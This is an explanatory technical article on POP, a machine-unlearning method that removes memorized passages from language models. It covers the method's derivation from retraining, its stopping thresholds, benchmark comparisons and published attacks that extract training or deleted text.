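# POP: removing memorized text from a language model by approximating retraining

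## Memorized text and its removal by gradient ascent

POP (Privacy Protection via Optimal Parameters) is a method for making a trained language model forget chosen passages of its training text while preserving its other abilities. Lee, Rim and colleagues introduced it in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024). It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to change a model after training so that particular training data stop influencing it. POP builds on gradient ascent, an older and cruder method, and most of its design addresses that method's problems.

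### How a model comes to store its training text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probability. For a sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the quantity to minimize, the loss, is

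$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A position where the model gave the true token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one where it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, a long series of small steps $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step.

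This loss falls when the model learns general regularities of language, and also when it memorizes a particular passage, storing it word for word. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) counts a string as memorized if it follows some prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string as its most likely continuation. In the paper's example, the prompt is a copyright line from a code file, up to the programmer's first name, and the model completes it with the programmer's email address.

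Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorized. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it returns the other 50 exactly.

Recent models still do this. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models, among them the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents and searched each model's whole training corpus for what came back. Between 9.0 and 13.6 percent of the outputs contained a verbatim stretch of at least 50 training tokens. Only 1.0 to 2.2 percent reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the prompted document, so most of the copied text came from somewhere else in the corpus. Commercial chatbots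 are not exempt either. Ahmed and colleagues simply asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening, and recovered 76.8 and 70.3 percent of the book nearly word for word. (Most of the other books they tried yielded far less.)

### Deletion requests and the cost of retraining

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data, a right known as the right to be forgotten. Personal data in a database can be removed by deleting a record, but a language model has no separate record to delete because all the training passages adjust the same parameters.

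The obvious way to remove a memorized passage is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This guarantees removal because the new model was never trained on the passage. But Chu and colleagues put retraining at 900 to 1,800 days on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about a thousandth of a day for unlearning, and the next removal request would require retraining again.

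Deduplication and differential privacy are established privacy techniques, but they are applied before or during training and can't remove a specific passage from a trained model. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the corpus before training, because models memorize repeated text more readily. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single example, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

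The forget set is the training sequences that the model is to forget. The retain set is other training data that a method uses to preserve the model's general behaviour. In theory it is everything outside the forget set, but in practice it is a sample. The retrained model is one trained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning does this training, while approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to get close to the retrained one with a few parameter updates. Because retraining is too expensive, researchers can't directly check how close an approximate method has come. They instead measure how much of the forget set the model still reproduces and how well it does on ordinary tasks.

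### Reversing the training step

The method that POP sets out to improve comes from Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023. They kept the training loss and changed the sign of the step. For a sequence $x^F$ in the forget set, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^F;\theta)$$

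Each step now raises the loss on the passage, which makes its tokens less probable. That is the whole method. (Lee and colleagues label it UL in their comparisons.)

The simplicity of gradient ascent causes two problems, both visible in its formula. First, the loss has no upper limit, because a token's negative log probability grows without bound as its probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore never converges, and someone has to decide when to stop it. Second, the update has no term for any other text, so the objective doesn't penalize a step that suppresses an address but also damages the model's grammar.

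### Two scores and a stopping rule

To decide when to stop, Jang and colleagues measured two things. Memorization accuracy (MA), which they took from earlier work by Tirumala and colleagues, is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is the true one:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

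Extraction likelihood (EL) is their own. It lets the model write freely from each prefix of the sequence and compares the result with the true remainder in runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, known as $n$-grams:

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{k=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{OVERLAP}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{\le k}),\, x_{>k}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{\le k})$ is the model's continuation after the first $k$ tokens, and OVERLAP is the fraction of that continuation's $n$-grams that also occur in the true remainder. A longer prefix gives an attacker more context, so averaging over all prefixes covers attacks of different strengths.

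Chu and colleagues calculate both scores for a sentence from a code file, "This file is part of EasyBuild created by the HPC team." It has 12 tokens, counting the full stop. The table shows the calculation for one model, with $n = 3$.

| Tokens given | True next token | Model's top choice | 3-grams of the continuation found in the true text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | file | program | 2 of 9 |
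| 2 | is | is | 2 of 8 |
| 3 | part | part | 1 of 7 |
| 4 | of | of | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | EasyBuild | PyGithub | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | created | . | 0 of 4 |
| 7 | by | by | 0 of 3 |
| 8 | the | the | 0 of 2 |
| 9 | HPC | VSC | 0 of 1 |
| 10 | team | team | – |
| 11 | . | , | – |

The model's top choice is right at 6 of 11 positions, so MA is 0.545. The nine overlap fractions average 0.109, which is EL<sub>3</sub>. The model got mostly boilerplate right and missed both names. MA gives "of" the same weight as "EasyBuild", so a sentence can get a middling MA just because its wording is conventional. EL is harder to score on by luck, especially as $n$ grows, and this sentence scores zero with $n = 10$. Jang and colleagues used EL<sub>10</sub> because they considered ten consecutive correct tokens a successful extraction.

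Even text that a model has never seen gets a score above zero on both measures, because language is partly predictable. Jang and colleagues therefore took unseen text as the standard. They computed both scores on 10,000 sequences from the held-out part of the training corpus and called the averages the forgetting threshold. A sequence $x$ counts as forgotten once

$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{EL}_n(x') \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MA}(x) \le \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'} \mathrm{MA}(x')$$

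where $D'$ is the unseen text. At that point unlearning stops.

Later work supports using a baseline. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 2 32B completed unseen ten-token passages from Wikipedia about 24 percent as often as ones from its training data, so a raw count of short matches overstates memorization. The paper treats a score above the baseline as evidence that the model memorized the text, but not a score below it as evidence that the model didn't, since another prompt might still bring the text out. The forgetting threshold depends on inferring from a low score that the text is not memorized. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may be more complicated than a change of prefix length, and that the threshold depends on the choice of unseen text. They also applied the threshold to the average over a group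 of sequences, so a group can pass while one of its sequences remains easy to extract.

### What gradient ascent did to GPT-Neo

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile, at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The passages to forget came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public set of 15,000 Pile sequences, each 200 tokens long, chosen because they are fairly easy to extract. They drew 32 sequences at random, ran gradient ascent until the group met the threshold, and repeated this with five different draws. They measured general ability by average accuracy on nine benchmarks of language understanding, common sense and science, and by average F1, which measures word overlap with a reference reply, on four dialogue tasks. The table shows percentages before and after unlearning.

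| Model size | EL<sub>10</sub> | MA | Benchmark accuracy | Dialogue F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model had memorized the most text, yet its performance fell the least. It also needed the fewest passes over the forget set, about 11 compared with 17 for the smallest. Each pass was a single parameter update, so unlearning took very little computation. By the paper's own figures, training a comparable 2.7-billion-parameter model takes roughly four million times as much. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners", though three sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend. Lee and colleagues later found large performance losses when they applied gradient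 ascent to OPT models of similar size.

The averages also obscure large differences between runs. On Lambada, a benchmark in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 62.2 before unlearning and between 56.9 and 70.1 afterwards, depending on which 32 sequences it unlearned. The smallest model started at 37.6 and scored 45.6 after unlearning one set of sequences but 2.6 after another. The kind of text matters too. In a separate test on the middle model, with eight sequences at a time and ten passes, unlearning company emails lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning the background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5.

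Perplexity worsened more than the benchmark scores did. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On held-out Pile text it rose from 10.4 to 17.9 for the largest model and from 17.8 to 578 for the smallest. Jang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent flattens the probabilities while mostly leaving the top-ranked token in place, which would explain why benchmarks that depend on the ranking hardly change. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the benchmarks miss some of the damage. One of their sample outputs also suggests damage. Before unlearning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model could complete a publisher's list of office addresses in full from its first 100 tokens. Afterwards it reproduced about 3 percent of the remainder and then produced rambling text about levels one, two and three.

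### Many sequences, at once or in turn

Forgetting 128 sequences at once substantially harmed models of every size. In the largest model, average accuracy fell from 52.3 to a mean of about 44 over five draws (50.2, 49.8, 48.4, 38.7 and 34.8). The damage ranged from modest to severe depending on the draw, and there was no way to know beforehand how bad it would be.

Jang and colleagues then split the 128 sequences into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, each to the threshold. Average accuracy barely changed. Groups already forgotten stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two passes. The researchers guess that the challenge sequences resemble one another, so forgetting some brings the model close to forgetting the rest. If they are right, the result may not apply to deletion requests from unrelated people about unrelated texts.

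*Preserving Privacy Through Dememorization* (Kassem, Mahmoud and Saad, 2023) presents DeMem, which uses reinforcement learning instead of gradient ascent to steer the model away from the true continuation of a given prefix. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DeMem preserves the model's abilities better than gradient ascent. They object that it needs the text preceding each target, since one target may follow many different texts in the training data.

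Deletion requests keep arriving for as long as a model is in use, so a trial with only four groups is short. Lee and colleagues argue that gradient ascent makes only part of the parameter change that retraining would make, so every request leaves some error behind. The next request starts from parameters that already contain this error, and over many requests the errors may add up until the model is useless.

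## How POP turns retraining into a training objective

If gradient ascent makes only part of the change that retraining would make, it should be possible to write down the missing part. Lee and colleagues do this by comparing two training runs, one with the target sequence and one without, and turning the difference into a loss. The algebra is exact at first but relies on approximations in several later steps.

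### Two training runs, subtracted

The training run in the derivation is simpler than a real one. The model goes through the $N$ training sequences once and takes one step of plain gradient descent for each, with a step size of 1. Let $\theta_j$ be the parameters after the $j$-th sequence, and let the target be the $n$-th. The original model is then

$$\theta_{\text{ptr}} = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_{i-1})$$

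The retrained model takes the same steps up to $n-1$, skips the target and carries on:

$$\theta_{\text{rtr}} = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_{i-1}) - \sum_{i=n+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta^*_{i-1})$$

The asterisk marks the parameters of the run without the target. After the skipped step both runs process the same text, but from different parameters, so their gradients differ. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the starting point and the first $n-1$ steps:

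$$\theta_{\text{rtr}} = \theta_{\text{ptr}} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_n;\theta_{n-1}) + S$$

$$S = \sum_{i=n+1}^{N} \big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_{i-1}) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta^*_{i-1})\big]$$

The gradient of $x_n$ reverses the one step that the target caused, which is what gradient ascent tries to do. Training on the target also changed the model's errors on everything that came later, and so changed every later step a little. The correction $S$, which gradient ascent leaves out, accounts for these later changes.

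Nobody can compute $S$ for a real model. Half of it requires the parameters before every later step of the original run, which would take a saved copy of the model for each training sequence. The other half requires the corresponding parameters from the run without the target, and the only way to get them is to retrain.

Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the target came just before the last sequence, so that $N = n+1$ and the sum has a single term. Because the run without the target skips step $n$, $\theta^*_n$ is simply $\theta_{n-1}$, and

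$$S = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{n+1};\theta_n) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{n+1};\theta_{n-1})$$

This is the simplest case that needs a correction. If the target had come last, $S$ would be zero and reversing its step would be enough. In a real corpus, millions of sequences may follow the target. The target may also occur many times, as memorized text often does, but the derivation covers only one occurrence.

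Even the short version needs $\theta_n$ and $\theta_{n-1}$, which are rarely available. In place of $\theta_n$, Lee and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model. In place of $\theta_{n-1}$ they use the model that they are unlearning, which starts as another copy. They then repeat the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^F;\theta) + S, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^R;\theta_{\text{ptr}}) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^R;\theta)$$

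where $x^F$ comes from the forget set and $x^R$ from the retain set. The paper describes this as running until the parameters converge to $\theta_{\text{rtr}}$. But the exact equation describes a single jump, and nothing in the derivation shows that repeating an approximate version of it ends in the same place.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, that starts at 0. The forget sequence has the gradient $0.2(\theta-10)$, so training on it pulls $\theta$ towards 10. The retain sequence has the gradient $0.5(\theta-4)$, so training on it pulls $\theta$ towards 4.

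Training on the forget sequence and then the retain sequence gives

$$0 - 0.2(0-10) = 2, \qquad 2 - 0.5(2-4) = 3$$

Retraining uses the retain sequence alone and gives $0 - 0.5(0-4) = 2$. Unlearning should therefore move the parameter from 3 to 2.

The forget gradient at the time of training was $-2$. Adding it to 3 gives 1, which is too low. The forget step had already moved the parameter closer to 4, so the retain step after it was shorter by 1 than it would have been without the forget step. The correction $S = 0.5(2-4) - 0.5(0-4) = 1$ adds this difference back, giving $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$.

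That calculation used the intermediate values 0 and 2. The practical update has only the final value, 3, and behaves differently.

| Updates | POP's update | Gradient ascent alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −2.10 |
| 4 | −0.55 | −4.52 |
| Limit | −1.67 | none |

The first update is the same for both, because $S$ is zero while the two copies of the model are identical. After that $S$ pulls the parameter back towards 3, more strongly the further it has moved, until the two forces balance at −1.67. Gradient ascent has no such balance, and its steps keep growing. (POP's update settles here only because the retain gradient is the steeper of the two. If the slopes were swapped, it would diverge as well.)

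POP's update passes the retrained value on its first step and keeps going. Smaller steps would only delay this, because the update reverses the target's step at every iteration, whereas the exact equation reverses it only once. Multiplying $S$ by 3.2 would make the update settle at exactly 2, but finding this factor requires already knowing the retrained value. The result therefore depends on when the updates stop, so POP needs a forgetting threshold, as gradient ascent does.

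A method that raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set should stop when the forget loss reaches the retrained model's value, but that value is unknown, and the right stopping point may differ between examples. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this the "missing targets" problem. It proposes estimating the retrained model's outputs and fine-tuning towards them on both forget and retain examples, so that training converges to the right point, to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

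### From gradients to losses

To train with standard software, Lee and colleagues convert the two gradient terms into losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{asc}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^F}[\log p_\theta(x)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^R}[\log p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pop}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{asc}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

Here $D^F$ is the forget set, $D^R$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss, which POP sets to 1 "for simplicity". Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{asc}}$ is gradient ascent on the forget set.

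The retain loss, though, does not reproduce $S$. Its first term depends only on the frozen model, so it is constant in $\theta$ and contributes no gradient. This leaves ordinary next-token training on the retain set. Lee and colleagues call this version POP♭, credit it to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, and use it as a comparison. It is the hard-label variant because its training target at each position is the one token that came next in the text.

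The hard-label variant loses a useful property of $S$, which is zero at the original parameters. The ordinary loss generally has a nonzero gradient there, since the original model does not predict the retain text perfectly. The variant therefore keeps training the model on a small sample of text even before unlearning has done any damage. In the one-parameter example it moves first to 2.1 and eventually settles at 0. As it happens, 2.1 is closer to the retrained value than POP's 1.6, so the case for POP's version has to rest on how real language models behave. (On benchmarks POP did keep more ability.)

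POP restores the property with soft labels. The training target is now the original model's full probability distribution over the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that at some position the original model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.5, "Tuesday" 0.3 and "Friday" 0.2, and that the retain text has "Tuesday". A language model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the gradient on each score is the current probability minus the label. With the hard label the gradients are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, so training immediately favours "Tuesday". With soft labels all three are zero. If unlearning later shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the soft-label gradients become −0.1, 0.1 and 0, which push the model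 back towards its original prediction.

The soft-label loss replaces $S$ but does not follow from it. Lee and colleagues could have computed the missing gradient on the frozen model and used the update as derived. They chose soft labels so that the model would forget the target "without deviating too much from the initial state". That reason is sensible, but it is separate from the argument about retraining.

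### Gradient ascent with a KL penalty

The soft-label loss is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position

$$-\sum_v p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}}(v)\log p_\theta(v) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big) - \sum_v p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}}(v)\log p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}}(v)$$

The last term depends only on the frozen model, so it is constant and does not affect training. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two distributions match, so its gradient is zero at the original parameters. POP therefore trains by gradient ascent on the forget set, with a KL penalty on the retain set.

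Other researchers had used this loss some months before POP. In January 2024, Maini, Feng and colleagues published *TOFU*, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. One of their baselines, "KL Minimization", adds the same penalty to gradient ascent, with the divergence in the same direction and a weight of 1. Another, "Gradient Difference", has the form of the hard-label variant, which they also credit to Liu and colleagues.

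*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists two methods from 2023, by Yao and colleagues and by Chen and Yang, that combined gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set and other terms. It writes the divergence the other way round, as $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_{\text{ptr}}})$. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from a different group, also includes gradient ascent with a KL penalty. It describes the penalty only in words and cites both papers for it, so the direction is unclear.

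POP's direction mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to tokens that were likely under the original model, while the reverse direction mainly penalizes it for giving too much to tokens that were unlikely. The two penalties are almost equal for small changes, so the choice of direction matters mostly once unlearning has changed the model a lot.

POP added the derivation, which gives a reason for a retain term that vanishes at the original model. It also applied the loss to verbatim passages from pretraining data, tested it on a long series of deletion requests, and directly compared hard and soft labels. Its experiments include no other method that uses a KL penalty.

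The same four researchers later dropped the soft-label loss for a related task, removing everything a model knows about a person. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) combines ordinary next-token training on the retain set with a penalty on the distance between the new parameters and the original ones. For the forget set, it uses the loss of Zhang and colleagues, which pushes more weakly as a passage becomes improbable. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, and Zhang and colleagues say it may first bring the model closer to the retrained one and then move it away without limit.

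### How close the loss gets to retraining

The "optimal parameters" in POP's full name are those of the retrained model. Lee and colleagues did not retrain any model to see how close POP came. *TOFU* and *MUSE* make this comparison practical by adding the forget set in a short round of fine-tuning, so retraining only requires repeating the fine-tuning without that set. Both benchmarks test POP's loss, but not with its own stopping rule.

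The table gives results from *MUSE* for a 7-billion-parameter model that had to forget a set of BBC news articles. The first column measures how closely the model's continuations match the true text. The others measure how well its answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones. All scores run from 0 to 100, and a perfect method would match the retrained model in every column.

| Model | Text overlap, forget set | Answers, forget set | Answers, retain set |
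| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With ordinary retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| With KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

The KL penalty preserved the most knowledge of the retain set, but it left more of the forget set memorized than retraining did. The ordinary retain loss pushed text overlap far below the retrained model's level. When the same benchmark used the *Harry Potter* books as the forget set, the KL version nearly matched the retrained model on text overlap (16.0 against 14.3) but scored only 37.2 on the retain set, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. All these figures depend on the benchmark's stopping rule, which allowed at most ten passes and ended a run early if its retain score fell below the retrained model's.

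On *TOFU*, the outcome depended heavily on how much the model had to forget. *MEOW* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a general ability score of 0.62 for the retrained Llama 2 model. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 0.53 after forgetting 1 percent of the authors, 0.35 after 5 percent and 0.05 after 10 percent. POP's forget sets, at 32 passages each, are closest in size to the 1 percent case, which covers two authors and 40 question-answer pairs. Still, these results give no reason to think that minimizing the loss leads to the retrained model, so "optimal" describes POP's aim rather than a demonstrated result.

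### Retraining as the standard

Retraining is also a less well-defined target than the derivation suggests. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets. The models diverged within a few steps, and forgetting was usually slowest when the dataset had come last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted responses by an average of 14.9 if their dataset had come first and 2.9 if it had come last. POP's derivation assumes that the text to be removed appeared near the end of training, but most text that people want to remove in practice appeared earlier.

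For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that two models trained on the same data in different orders move apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. The proof applies only to methods that use the forget set alone, so it does not cover POP. But the one-parameter example shows that adding a retain term does not remove the problem. If the retain step comes first, training ends at 3.6 instead of 3, while the retrained value is still 2. POP's update then settles at −0.67 instead of −1.67.

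A separate objection is that retraining may not protect the deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, consider an attacker who has access to the model from before the deletion as well as the retrained one. This is realistic for open models, since anyone may have kept the earlier download. The difference between the two models' predictions points towards the deleted text. The attack exaggerates that difference when choosing each next token:

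$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

When $w$ is above 1, the attack favours tokens that are more probable under the old model than under the new one. It also excludes tokens that are very improbable under the old model, which keeps the output coherent.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attack recovered the rest exactly. As in *MUSE*, they retrained only by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. On the *MUSE* data with the small model Phi-1.5, the attacker recovered 10.1 percent of the passages using the model from before deletion, 0.4 percent using the retrained model, and 22.4 percent using both. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 38.4, 1.3 and 43.8 percent.

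The retrained models leaked almost nothing on their own, so retraining removed the text from them. The attacker could have recovered much of the same text from the old model alone, especially with Llama 2. But comparing the old model with the retrained one made the deleted passages easier to find than if nobody had asked for their deletion. Even a version of POP that reproduced the retrained model exactly would have this weakness if the original model had already been released.

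## When a sequence counts as forgotten

POP's result depends on when its updates stop. Lee and colleagues kept the forgetting threshold of Jang and colleagues, which uses two scores, extraction likelihood (EL) and memorization accuracy (MA). They found a flaw in both scores and added a third.

### True tokens in second place

Both scores depend only on the model's top choices. MA counts how often they match the true token, and Jang and colleagues generated the continuations for EL by greedy decoding, which always takes the top choice. A true token in second place therefore adds nothing to MA and doesn't appear in the continuation used to compute EL, whether its probability is 0.48 or 0.0001. Most deployed models instead sample each token at random according to its probability, so a token at 0.48 comes up almost half the time.

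Remnant memorization accuracy (RMA) replaces MA's yes-or-no count with the probability itself:

$$\mathrm{RMA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a memorized passage ends in a door code of three tokens. After unlearning, the model gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.48, each just behind a rival. Over these three positions MA is 0 and RMA is 0.44. The chance of sampling the whole code is 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.48, or 8.6 percent, and an attacker who draws 50 samples gets it at least once with probability

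$$1 - (1 - 0.0864)^{50} \approx 0.99$$

The attacker would still have to pick the right code from about eight common candidates, two tokens at each position, but that is little protection for a door code.

### Where the thresholds come from

To set the thresholds, Lee and colleagues averaged each score over 10,000 unseen texts from the Pile. They drew the texts in proportion to the corpus's mix, so 2,739 were web pages, 1,920 were biomedical papers and 20 were company emails. POP stops when the forget set's average on each of the three scores falls below that score's threshold, shown here in percent.

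| Model | Study | EL<sub>10</sub> | MA | RMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 2.7B | Lee and colleagues | 6.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Lee and colleagues | 8.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Jang and colleagues | 5.5 | 34.0 | – |

Each model needs its own thresholds, because a better model predicts unseen text better. The RMA threshold is 41.5 for the smallest GPT-Neo and 49.6 for the largest.

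The last two rows describe the same model and supposedly the same procedure, yet the MA thresholds differ by more than 21 points. Unlearning stops sooner with the higher threshold. Gradient ascent on this model took an average of 6.2 passes over the forget set in the later study and 10.8 in the earlier one. POP's runs ended with an average MA of 45.9, which would not have counted as forgotten under the earlier study's threshold.

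Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to copyright. The original Pile was no longer available, so they used a version without two book collections, two sets of subtitles and a collection of web pages. They expect this to have little effect on how the methods compare. The missing text probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if GPT-Neo got every token of that text wrong, the text would have to make up 39 percent of the earlier sample to lower the average from 55.5 to 34.0. If GPT-Neo got one token in five right, the share would have to be 61 percent. Other parts of the measurement may also have differed, such as text length, which matters because a model predicts better with more context. Jang and colleagues used texts of 200 tokens, but Lee and colleagues don't state the length of theirs.

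### A better score or a stricter threshold

To compare the three scores, Lee and colleagues unlearned three copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B with POP, using a different score to decide when to stop each one. They gave each copy the first half of a target sequence and sampled 50 continuations. They used top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, with $p$ set to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. They measured how much the continuations overlapped with the true second half using two standard measures, BLEU for runs of words and chrF for runs of characters. Continuations from the copy stopped at the RMA threshold overlapped least on both.

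The paper's sample outputs, for the header of a software licence, show the same order. The copy stopped by EL<sub>10</sub> reproduced the next sentence of the licence and started on the one after. The copy stopped by MA reproduced the first sentence and then diverged from the licence, while the copy stopped by RMA diverged at the third word. The EL<sub>10</sub> copy wrote more than ten true tokens in a row, which is what EL<sub>10</sub> counts, but it could still meet the threshold because the threshold is above zero and applies to an average.

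This test doesn't establish that RMA is the better score. More unlearning leaves less overlap, whichever score is used to decide when to stop, so the result could mean only that the model reached the RMA threshold last. A lower MA threshold might have done as well or better. With the earlier study's MA threshold of 34.0, POP would have continued past the point where its main runs on this model met the RMA threshold. A fairer test would compare models after the same amount of unlearning and check which score best predicts how much text an attacker can sample from them.

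Individual runs also raise doubts about how much RMA added on GPT-Neo. In four of the five POP runs on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the forget set met the MA and RMA thresholds at the same checkpoint. One reason is that each pass is a single large update. In one run, a single pass took MA from 58.2 to 49.0, past its threshold of 54.2, and RMA from 54.2 to 44.7, past its threshold of 48.1.

The two checkpoints also coincided in four of five runs on the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the size used in the metric test. In the fifth run, RMA was already 47.9, below its threshold of 49.6, when the forget set met the MA threshold. So the RMA threshold did not require more unlearning than the MA threshold in any of these five runs. The metric test must have involved a run in which it did.

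RMA mattered more for the OPT models. In all five runs on the smallest one, RMA was still between 35.9 and 37.9, above its threshold of 31.0, when the forget set met the MA threshold. The EL<sub>10</sub> threshold was the easiest to meet on that model. Two of the five forget sets met it before any unlearning, even though the model's top prediction was correct at about half of their positions.

### What an average can hide

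RMA has its own weakness. It is the mean of a text's token probabilities, but the chance of sampling the text depends on their product. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as two with probabilities of 1 and 0, but the model generates the first pair a quarter of the time and never generates the second.

For a given mean token probability, the product of the probabilities is largest when they are all equal, so the chance of sampling all $m$ tokens, starting from the first, is at most $\mathrm{RMA}^m$. For a 200-token passage at GPT-Neo 2.7B's threshold, that is less than one in $10^{60}$.

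The private part of a passage is usually much shorter than the whole passage. Suppose the passage contains a 20-token address, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.99 and every other token 0.4. RMA is then 0.46, which meets the threshold, but anyone who supplies the text before the address gets the full address 82 percent of the time.

One solution is to score only the private tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, do this with a forgetting score for a private string $y$ that follows a context $c$:

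$$\mathrm{FS}(c, y) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid c) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid c)$$

Here $p(y \mid c)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, computed with the model before and after unlearning. If the original model was almost certain of the address in the example, the address's forgetting score would be close to zero, a sign that unlearning had barely affected it. The drawback is that someone has to mark which tokens are private, which is easy for an email address but much harder for a paragraph about someone's illness.

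Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, went the other way and extended RMA from single sequences to whole documents. For $M$ documents of $n$ tokens each, their score is

$$\mathrm{DRMA} = \frac{n-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{RMA}(d_i)$$

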